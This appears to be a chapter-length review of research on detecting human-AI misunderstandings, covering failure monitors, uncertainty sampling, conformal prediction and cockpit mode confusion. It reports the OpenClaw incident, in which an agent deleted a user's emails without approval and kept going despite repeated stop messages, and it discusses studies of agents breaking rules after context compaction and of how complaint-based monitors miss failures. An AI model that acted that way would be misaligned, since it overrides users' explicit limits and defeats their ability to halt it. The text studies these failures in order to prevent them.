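In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how often users react to an assistant's failures. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, judge whether each of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat contained a failure. They counted a failure as visible if the user corrected the assistant, showed frustration, asked a pointed question or restated the request, and as invisible otherwise. They classed a conversation as mixed if the user caught one problem and missed another.

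Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations. The failures were visible in 7,632 of these (12%), invisible in 49,368 (79%) and mixed in 5,557 (9%). Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor relying on overt signals would catch just 12% of failures. A fairer figure is 21%, since the mixed conversations also contain a reaction, but the monitor would still miss nearly four in five.

Three patterns account for most of the invisible failures. In the "silent mismatch", the assistant pursues a goal the user didn't have, and its answer is plausible enough that neither side mentions the mismatch. This is the clearest case of misunderstanding among the three. In the "confidence trap", the assistant states something false and the user believes it, even though the assistant may have understood the request. In the "walkaway", the user stops writing with the request unresolved. The walkaway is the most common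 pattern and the hardest to verify, because Opus had to infer dissatisfaction from the end of the transcript.

The 79% figure for invisible failures depends heavily on the length of the conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user turn, 50% of failures were invisible. The 50% figure is better for judging a monitor that reads users' replies, while the 79% covers all conversations on such a service, including those of people who ask once and leave.

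Humans did not judge most of the conversations, so the findings depend on the models' labels. Three models first tagged each turn with 63 possible signals, and Opus then judged each conversation from a short report of the tags, without rereading the transcript. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their decisions when they worked from the reports, compared with 86% when they worked from the transcripts. But both read the same report, which makes agreement easier, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right. The models also agreed much more on what users did than on some of the signs in the assistant's replies. Kappa was 0.70 for "the user corrects the AI" but 0.20 for "the AI makes a silent assumption", the signal closest to a misreading.

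This study and much of Shaikh and colleagues' work rest on WildChat, whose users talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Potts and Sudhof therefore gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

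The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Opus was now grading its own answers and those of its peers. Potts and Sudhof attribute part of its earlier success as a grader to being far more capable than the models it graded. The finding that failures are still invisible is much less informative, because nobody replied to the new answers and so no user could object to them. The rerun also can't show how newer models behave over several turns, where most repair takes place.

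The labelling models judged that the original assistants went ahead without a needed clarification in 39.5% of these conversations, compared with 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Silent assumptions fell from 15.8% with the original assistants to 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The labelling models agreed poorly on both signs, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but newer models evidently still guess quite often.

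### Friction in 2026

More recently, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examined 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, and Anthropic's analysis tool Clio had language models answer them for each conversation. The researchers received grouped counts and never saw the conversations themselves.

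They found friction in 49.7% of conversations. Friction is much broader than misunderstanding, because it covers anything that slows the user's progress, including false statements, a web page the assistant can't open and a task beyond its abilities. The assistant caused 38.6% of these cases and the user 19.4%. In the remaining 42.0%, the two compounded each other's problems, typically when the user left something out and the assistant filled the gap wrongly. This last group, about 21% of all conversations, is the closest to a breakdown of understanding.

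Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. They repaired in 49.7% and reformulated in 22.3%. Clio also labelled friction as productive if it led to clarification, learning or a better result, and friction was productive much more often with some moves than with others.

| What the user did | Friction labelled productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
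| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Any move to settle what was meant, such as a clarifying question | 67.1% |
| Any repair | 61.8% |

Rewording a request worked less well than correcting the assistant. Friction was unproductive in 19.8% of the cases where users reworded the request, and in 40.4% of those where they tried again after removing an image. A likely reason is that users who correct the assistant identify what went wrong, while those who reword the request leave it to guess again. However, people who can pinpoint an error in the assistant's reasoning may know the subject better and might have done well anyway.

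The 0.8% figure for restarts is almost certainly too low, because Clio could detect a restart only if the user began again within the same chat, whereas Shaikh and colleagues also counted new sessions. The researchers checked each label on ten WildChat conversations and adjusted the instructions until the model matched the human labels on those ten, which is weak evidence that it would match them on others. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, so a task like the account deletion falls outside the study.

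Shao and colleagues found that users responded actively to 78.7% of friction, while Potts and Sudhof found that users did not react to 79% of failures. These two large studies probably differ because they count different things. Friction is easiest to see when the user pushes back, and a false answer that the user accepts causes no friction. The findings can both be true if users usually act on the trouble they notice but fail to notice most of it.

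### What happens after the user objects

A user's objection helps only if the system responds to it sensibly. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 maths problems, about half of which had no solution because of missing or impossible information. After each answer, they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was wrong for every solvable problem.

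On the solvable problems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a right first answer at least 98% of the time. A DeepSeek model abandoned 43% of its right answers after a plain "Are you sure?", and a small Mistral model abandoned 36%. The models that kept their right answers often kept their wrong ones too. GPT-4o kept around 72% of its wrong answers, while the DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70% of them. For the better models, the percentages for wrong answers come from small samples, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only about 50 solvable problems wrong.

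Even GPT-4o and Claude changed their answers more often when they had correctly said that a problem had no solution. GPT-4o replaced 10 to 14% of those answers with wrong ones, and Claude replaced a larger share. Suggesting 36 as the answer also had the most effect on these problems. After that suggestion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems, while GPT-4o was not drawn toward that number. A vague instruction resembles an unsolvable problem in that the words alone don't determine an answer, so a leading question may influence a model's response to it more than it should.

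All five models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and arithmetic differs from interpreting a request. If the manager says "shouldn't it be 36?", she may be wrong, and the agent should check the sum. If she says "I meant the closed accounts", the agent should accept that, because she knows best what she meant. A system that treats both replies alike will either give up correct facts or defend its misreading. If she writes only "Are you sure?", the agent can't tell whether she doubts the sum or its reading of her request, so it should show the number and the rule it used before changing either.

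Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, observed how GPT-4.1 handled repairs in a joint task. One partner could see a target pattern and had to tell the other which four of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, and where. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with the model. Half of them gave the instructions and half followed them. In half of the pairs, the instructor also received pictures of their partner's progress.

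The model sometimes ignored requests for confirmation. In one exchange a person asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. It also lost track of corrections. After one person told it to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees, it placed the same piece the wrong way round again in the next puzzle, so a monitor that counted the first correction as a successful repair would have been wrong.

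### When users stop objecting

The puzzle study also showed that complaints can become rarer as errors become more common. Pairs without a shared picture made significantly more errors. But when people gave the instructions without seeing the board, both they and the model made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs than pairs with the picture. Most of their messages simply accepted what the other had said. Poelitz and colleagues had expected pairs without a shared picture to ask and correct more, as people do with each other. From reading the logs, they suspect that people gave up partly because the model didn't respond to their attempts. This explanation is tentative because the study had ten people in each arrangement and used a single model. Still, the manager is in the same position as the people without the picture, because she types instructions and can't see which accounts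 are disappearing.

Knowing that the other party is a machine has a similar effect. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk to a chatbot called Cleverbot under four arrangements. Some people read its replies on a screen, and others heard them from a person who repeated the chatbot's words aloud. Within each group, the researchers told some people in advance that the words came from a machine. People started repairs less often when they knew this, and also when they used the screen. (LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary for the public from the London School of Economics, says that the human speaker made no difference, but the article's own abstract says otherwise.)

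Cleverbot was a much weaker conversationalist than current assistants, and people have since had years of practice at correcting AI, so the experiment may exaggerate how reluctant they are to do so today. But most people use AI assistants by typing on a screen to something they know is a machine, which combines the two conditions that reduced repair.

### Watching for more than complaints

A monitor based on complaints would miss users who believe a wrong answer, give up silently, or try again elsewhere. It would do worst where repair is least likely, such as in tasks whose results the user can't see. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can run the code and are often experts, while silent mismatches were over-represented in creative writing. A low complaint rate may therefore mean that users can't spot the errors.

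Some of the missing failures leave traces that a monitor could use, and restarts are the most promising. Potts and Sudhof judged each conversation separately, so a user who retried the same request in a new chat would look like someone who had abandoned it. Linking each user's sessions, as Shaikh and colleagues did with the same collection, would recover some of these cases.

Leaving is much weaker evidence, because most people don't say thank you or goodbye to an assistant. Shao and colleagues found that in 81.5% of conversations users were blunt, giving bare commands without acknowledging the answers. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for tracing an AI agent's failures to their causes, nevertheless counts abrupt abandonment as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, alongside a click on the thumbs-down button. Leaving means more if the assistant had just asked a question or reported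 an unfinished task.

*TRACE* also illustrates how the way a monitor combines signs can discard evidence. Its detector gives each sign s a weight w_s and a confidence conf_s, and scores the session by its strongest sign:

c = max over s of (w_s × conf_s)

Explicit signs have a weight of 1.0, strong implicit signs 0.8 and medium ones 0.5. The detector sends a session on for investigation if it contains any explicit sign or scores at least 0.7. Because the formula takes the maximum, a session with only medium signs can never score more than 0.5, however many there are. The detector would therefore miss a user who rewords her question, becomes curt with the agent and then changes the subject, if it rated all three signs as medium. Corrections tend to follow one another, so a detector that added up evidence over several turns would be better suited to the problem.

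A long conversation can be another sign of trouble. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study in which people reported on their own chats, 30.0% of conversations with more than one prompt had failed, against 12.0% of those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. Shaikh and colleagues treat a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?" as a sign that understanding is going well. The two results are compatible because *MonitrLLM* counts every further prompt, including corrections. Length alone is a crude test, since a monitor that flagged every conversation with a second prompt would catch about 80% of the failures in that data, but seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

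Comparing users with themselves may be more useful. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested whether a program could detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message, using the users' own reports as the correct answers. The program could do this to some extent, and changes from the user's earlier behaviour and style seemed informative. If the manager usually writes full sentences and now types "closed ones. only", the change is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than the same message from someone who always writes that way. Dissatisfaction is still only a proxy for misunderstanding, since a manager may be content even when the agent has misread them.

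A few signs of trouble can appear even when the user notices nothing wrong. She may say early on that the company must keep every account with an unpaid invoice, and later ask the agent to delete all closed accounts, some of which have unpaid invoices. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) examines requests like this, which implicitly conflict with the user's own earlier requirements. Language models that had no instruction to look for such conflicts tended to follow the latest message, and a model asked to classify the messages often labelled real conflicts as normal dialogue. An agent could instead keep a list of the user's requirements and check each new action against it. A conflict might mean that she has changed her mind, so the agent would need to ask which instruction stands.

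These methods don't help with the manager who reads "Inactive accounts cleared" and moves on to other work. She has no reason to correct the agent, rephrase her request or return to the conversation, and if she replied "thanks", every detector described here would classify the exchange as a success.

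## Signs the system can find in its own state

Even when the manager notices nothing, the agent can check for signs of a misunderstanding before it deletes anything. It can test whether it would interpret her instruction the same way every time, and compare its confidence with past cases. If it has seen her make several choices, it can test whether any of its interpretations explains them. It can also check that it still has all her instructions, because it sometimes loses them during long tasks.

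### Sampling several readings

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different interpretations on different runs. The agent can use this variation to estimate how unsure it is:

1. Have the model interpret the instruction ten times, starting afresh each time.
2. Group the interpretations by the action they imply.
3. Measure how widely they spread across the groups.
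4. Ask the manager if the spread is above a threshold.

Suppose six of the ten samples choose accounts with no login in 90 days, three choose accounts closed more than two years ago, and one chooses accounts with no login in a year. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. The example gives about 1.3 bits. Ten identical samples would give 0, and a nine-to-one split about 0.47. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore ask the manager in the example but go ahead after a nine-to-one split.

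Grouping clarifications by meaning matters because a model can word one reading in many ways. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed possible clarifications of ambiguous and unambiguous questions from the AmbigQA collection. It produced four or five for 31.3% of the ambiguous questions and 32.2% of the unambiguous ones, so that count was no use for distinguishing them. After a program merged clarifications with the same meaning, the figures were 21.4% and 8.8%. Unambiguous questions still had 1.41 distinct readings on average, so an agent that asked whenever it found a second reading would often ask needlessly.

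*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts two interpretations as one if the same answer would satisfy both. For the account agent, two interpretations are the same if they lead it to delete the same accounts.

Entropy also doesn't measure how much the readings differ. A split between 9,000 accounts and 8,990 gets the same score as a split between 9,000 and 400. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) includes a request where this matters. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and calendar. In the test, a user in a hurry asks it to clean up a folder and delete the large files that cause lag. Those files could include both unneeded caches and backups that someone needs. An agent could factor in the size of the difference by averaging the damage done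 when two samples disagree, measured, for example, by the number of mismatched accounts.

Sampling can miss a reading. If the model arrives at the right reading 5% of the time, ten samples will all miss it in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). If it never arrives at that reading, more samples won't help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method on instructions to robots, varying the examples in the prompt 20 times. In some cases none of the 20 answers was right, and the method took 20 times as much computation as asking once.

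*CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that asks for clarification when entropy reaches a threshold. The paper notes that some questions produce consistent answers despite lacking essential information, while others produce varied answers although a reasonable assumption would settle them. The system therefore also has a language model judge whether the question is complete, and another model decides when the two signals conflict. A completeness check might flag that "inactive" has no date or definition, even if all ten sampled answers use 90 days.

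### Conformal prediction

The threshold of 0.5 bits was arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers and guarantees how often the right option will pass it. Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

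The language model first writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one by its letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option, f(y). To calibrate the system, people mark the correct option in N earlier cases, and a program gives each case a score:

κ = 1 − f(correct option)

A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call this value a quantile, written q̂. In a new case, the system keeps every option for which

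f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the account agent has 400 calibration cases and its owner accepts a 15% failure rate. The position is then 341, and if the score there is 0.8, the agent keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. It gives 0.60 to the 90-day reading, 0.30 to the closed accounts and less than 0.1 to everything else, so two options remain and it asks the manager which she means. If it had given 0.88 to the 90-day reading and 0.10 to the closed accounts, it would have gone ahead with the deletion.

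The method guarantees that the options kept include the right one at least 1 − ε of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the ordering. The chance that it falls among the lowest 341 is therefore 341/401, just over 85%. This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. Ren and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution.

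A system can use its model's confidence to decide when to ask for help even if that confidence is inaccurate. Ren and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 on kitchen tasks. GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain letters when choosing among lettered options. Both models planned correctly 87% of the time with help, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and PaLM-2L in 67%, because a poorer model keeps more options under consideration and so asks more often.

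Tasks with several steps break the assumption of independence, because each action changes the situation at the next step. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole plan as one case and score it by the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. They tested this version on a robot arm sorting toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials, so whether the method is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden each question is.

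*CoFineLLM* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuning the planning model and also scores a plan by its worst step. *CommCP* (2026) uses the method to coordinate several robots, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses it to translate instructions into formal logic.

The guarantee no longer applies when the cases change. If a company calibrates its agent on requests from the sales team and the legal department starts using it, or the supplier updates the model, the 85% figure may not hold. The figure is also an average over all requests. If one request in ten is a deletion, an agent could meet the target while keeping the right option in 90% of the other requests but only 40% of deletions.

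Even when the guarantee holds, the agent can fail in up to 15% of cases, sometimes without warning. If it leaves out the right option but keeps several others, the manager can see that hers is missing and stop the operation. If it keeps only one option and that option is wrong, it never asks her. A question also helps only if she answers correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

### When no reading explains the person

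Sampling and conformal prediction choose among readings the system can already produce, though KnowNo's "option not listed here" is a partial exception. Another approach is to test whether any of those readings fits what the person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot carrying a cup. Its owner keeps pushing the arm down because she wants cups to stay near the table, but the robot can't learn preferences about height above the table. Most learning methods would select whichever of the robot's hypotheses about her preferences fits best, even if none fits well.

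Their method uses a common model of how people act on their goals:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β·C_θ(u))

Here u is what the person does and θ is one hypothesis about what she wants. C_θ(u) is the cost of her action if that hypothesis is true, and the rationality parameter β sets how much less likely she is to take actions that serve the goal badly. At β = 0 she acts at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action for her goal.

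Designers often fix β in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows why a high value is risky. A higher β makes the robot more confident, but if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true goal falls exponentially. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the person's behaviour, separately for each hypothesis. The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every hypothesis.

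Suppose the agent shows the manager ten pairs of accounts and asks which account in each pair she would delete first. It has two hypotheses, that she wants to remove the accounts with the oldest logins or that she wants to remove those that use the most storage. If the worse choice in each pair always has a cost one unit higher than the better choice under each hypothesis, the best-fitting β for a hypothesis that matches k of her ten choices is ln(k / (10 − k)).

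If nine of her ten choices match the login hypothesis, its β is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the other choice looks like a slip. If five match the login hypothesis and the other five match the storage hypothesis, both get a β of 0, as if she had chosen at random. But she may have always chosen the account that its customer had closed, a factor neither hypothesis includes.

A poor fit to every hypothesis suggests a misunderstanding, because a careless person whose goal is among the hypotheses still acts on that goal most of the time, so one hypothesis keeps a fairly high β. If the person has some other goal, their choices don't consistently fit any hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues found this pattern when they gave a robot three demonstrations of moving a cup. After a computer-generated demonstration with no errors, the robot identified the right goal with the highest β available. After a person's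 slightly clumsy demonstration, it identified the same goal with a lower β. The last demonstration was also free of errors, but its goal was to keep the cup away from a person's body, which the robot could not represent. The robot spread its belief across every hypothesis, at the lowest values of β.

Someone acting at random would produce the same result, so the test cannot prove that the manager has a hidden goal. In either case the agent can't tell from her choices what she wants, and should ask. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that an assistive robot could ignore corrections it can't explain. That might suit a robot that people bump into by accident, but it would be a bad rule for the account agent, which would ignore the manager just when it had misunderstood her.

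An earlier version of this research, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), estimated β from real corrections. Twelve people each pushed a robot arm to change one feature, such as the angle of a cup. The researchers then calculated β for a robot that knew about that feature and for one that didn't.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the test's main weakness. A person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses while one of them still explains her behaviour fairly well, so the robot treats the difference as noise. This becomes more likely as the hypotheses become more varied, and only much more input from the person can expose it. The experiments used only a few features of a robot's movement. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost anything, so the test is probably weaker for language models. The test also needs several choices from the person, and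 the manager typed only one sentence.

### An instruction that disappeared

An agent can also understand a request correctly at first and later lose that understanding. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software that runs the agent replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. A rule from the start of the conversation stays in force only if the summary repeats it.

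Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described such a loss in posts on 23 February 2026. After using OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks, she gave it access to her real one. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process.

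The agent then began running commands to delete Yue's emails. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her posts on his weblog and described a screenshot of the exchange. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. None of these messages stopped it. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down its processes.

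The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered that it was not to act until she approved. It replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", and said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. It then wrote the rule into its memory file. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the small inbox had made her overconfident.

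The agent's reply, which seems to contradict her explanation, is weak evidence because her question restated the rule, and a language model can easily agree that it remembers something it has just read. Still, the explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is cautiously worded, recording that the agent "attempted to delete" emails and "reportedly" forced her to shut it down. Accounts of the damage also vary. An academic quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

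Experiments make Yue's explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and nearly the same instruction. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left out the instruction (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

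Summaries seem to lose constraints more often than other instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must not do. An agent can also reread its files to find out what it is building, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

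Summaries omit more constraints as the task goes on. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out 0.92 rules on average and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints. The average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Estimates of the overall loss vary just as widely. The summaries in the real coding sessions kept 81% of all instructions, while the summarising methods Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17%. Those tests mostly used smaller open models, on histories of about 100,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) with one added rule. Even the summaries in the coding sessions lost about one instruction in five, and more than one prohibition in three.

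### Keeping the rules outside the conversation

The remedy is to store the rules where compaction cannot alter them. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each of the user's messages and copy any lasting rule into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules. An agent with the list chose the permitted action on 93% to 96% of test questions, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% is little better than guessing.

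*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested a similar method on seven models. Each model received a rule, worked for a while, and then got a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of cases, and once software re-inserted the rule, they never broke it. Compaction had much more effect on a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, than on rules that models follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The manager's two-year definition of "inactive" belongs with the company's own rules, because nothing in a model's training would lead it to that figure.

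Chen's result for re-inserted rules comes from only 27 cases per model and is too optimistic as a general expectation. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, which shows that a model can still break a rule that is in its context.

The software should therefore also compare each consequential action with the stored rules before carrying it out. Suppose the account agent's record contains "delete only accounts closed more than two years ago" and "delete nothing until the manager approves the list". A short program can check every batch against both rules. If an account in the batch has no closing date, or there is no approval on file, the program blocks the delete command, whatever the model's summary contains. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) similarly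 advises users to configure the agent to require manual confirmation before high-risk operations, and to back up important files before the agent reorganises them.

A check of this kind is more reliable than the note Yue's agent wrote to itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the contents of the memory file effectively survive compaction, but the agent still has to obey them. An ordinary program can enforce a date or an approval, but a language model would have to judge a rule like "don't delete anyone important", and it could judge wrongly.

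The list of stored rules can be wrong too. The small model in Wang and colleagues' tests missed 5% to 10% of the rules, and a rule may stay on the list after the user withdraws it. A more serious problem is that the agent may record its own interpretation instead of what the manager meant. If it stores "inactive means no login in 90 days", all 9,000 accounts will pass the check. The agent should keep her exact words next to its interpretation, so that she or another reviewer can at least see where the 90 days came from.

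### Confident in the wrong reading

An agent that is sure of one wrong reading will pass all these checks, because nothing in its own state shows doubt. Its ten samples agree on 90 days, so the entropy is zero. It gives that reading a confidence of 0.97, so conformal prediction leaves one option. The manager's few earlier choices happen to fit the wrong reading, and the stored rule repeats it.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how often research agents, which search the web and write long reports, detect that a request is missing something. They found that real users' queries often leave out the scope of the question, its technical terms or the user's preferences about the answer. They removed this information from existing test questions and gave the questions to three agents without warning them that anything was missing. A model then classified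 each run, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 (kappa 0.92).

The figures below are for questions with all of this information removed. Each range covers three sets of questions.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
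| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of runs. When everything was removed from the questions, the answers scored 26% to 65% lower against what the original questions had asked for. But the proportion of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so a reader would not have noticed the drop in quality by checking the sources. Stating an assumption didn't reliably prevent the loss. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from runs that showed no awareness of the gap, possibly because agents notice only the more serious gaps.

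GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and the other two agents are small, so current systems may do better. A model may also be more cautious when told to delete something than when asked a research question.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, report that language models often recognise a question as ambiguous but rarely ask about it. When this happens, a separate check, such as sampling or conformal prediction, can detect the doubt and prompt a question. If the model has no doubt, evidence of a misunderstanding has to come from elsewhere, such as the log of earlier clear-outs.

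## Detecting that people no longer understand the system

An agent can understand an instruction correctly while the person giving it misunderstands the agent, as the manager did when she took "ready for removal" to mean that the accounts were gone. Checking the agent's state would not have caught this, because the agent had made no mistake. Detecting such a misunderstanding requires evidence of what the person believes, which researchers have been collecting from pilots since the 1980s.

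### Losing track of the mode

Suppose the account agent has a preview mode, in which it lists what it would delete, and a live mode, in which it deletes. If the manager thinks the agent is in preview mode when it is in live mode, she has mode confusion. If she then presses "run" expecting a preview, she makes a mode error, an action that fits a mode the agent isn't in.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how mode errors changed as automation became more capable. A word processor reacts only to its user, so a mode error requires the user to do something. An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. It can also change mode without pilot input, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, so pilots can make a mode error by doing nothing. They often discover the mistake through an automation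 surprise, when the aircraft does something they didn't expect or fails to do something they expected.

A pilot's own input can also change the mode without his realising it, as probably happened before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set earlier. In that range, the selection also switched the automation to OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew noticed the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

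Sarter and Woods also had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events designed to reveal what they understood. During an aborted take-off, 65% of them did not know that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they didn't disconnect it. In the debriefing, 15% of these pilots could describe the active modes correctly, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it during the take-off. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

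Some pilots entered a new target, such as a different altitude, without activating a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a human colleague, who would know to act on a new target. People who type instructions to an AI agent in plain English have even more reason to expect it to act on a new target.

Sarter and Woods attribute these problems to pilots' faulty mental models of the automation and to displays that don't make its behaviour clear. They quote Earl Wiener as saying that the questions pilots most often ask in automated cockpits concern the automation's current action, the reason for it and its next move. A person supervising an agent should be able to answer the same questions from the screen.

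### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. About ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

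France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The bureau had to infer the crew's beliefs from the voice and flight data recorders, so the report presents those beliefs as possibilities.

| What the aircraft's systems did | What the cockpit showed | What the pilot flying may have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the speed readings and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust | The disconnections and a maximum speed, but no minimum speed and no message about the faulty readings | The main danger was flying too fast |
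| Switched to "alternate law", a backup set of control rules without the usual protection against stalling | A message that protections were lost, among many others | The aircraft still could not stall |
| Removed the flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's steering, then restored it in a different mode | Crossbars calling for a slightly higher nose | The crossbars were right and the stall warning was wrong |

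The computers had disconnected the autopilot because the airspeed readings disagreed, but the messages showed only the consequences. The second co-pilot worked out part of the cause and said "we've lost the speeds" eleven seconds after the disconnection. Even so, neither pilot began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA suggests that the stream of other messages made the problem look more complicated. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, which would explain why he later reduced thrust, said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

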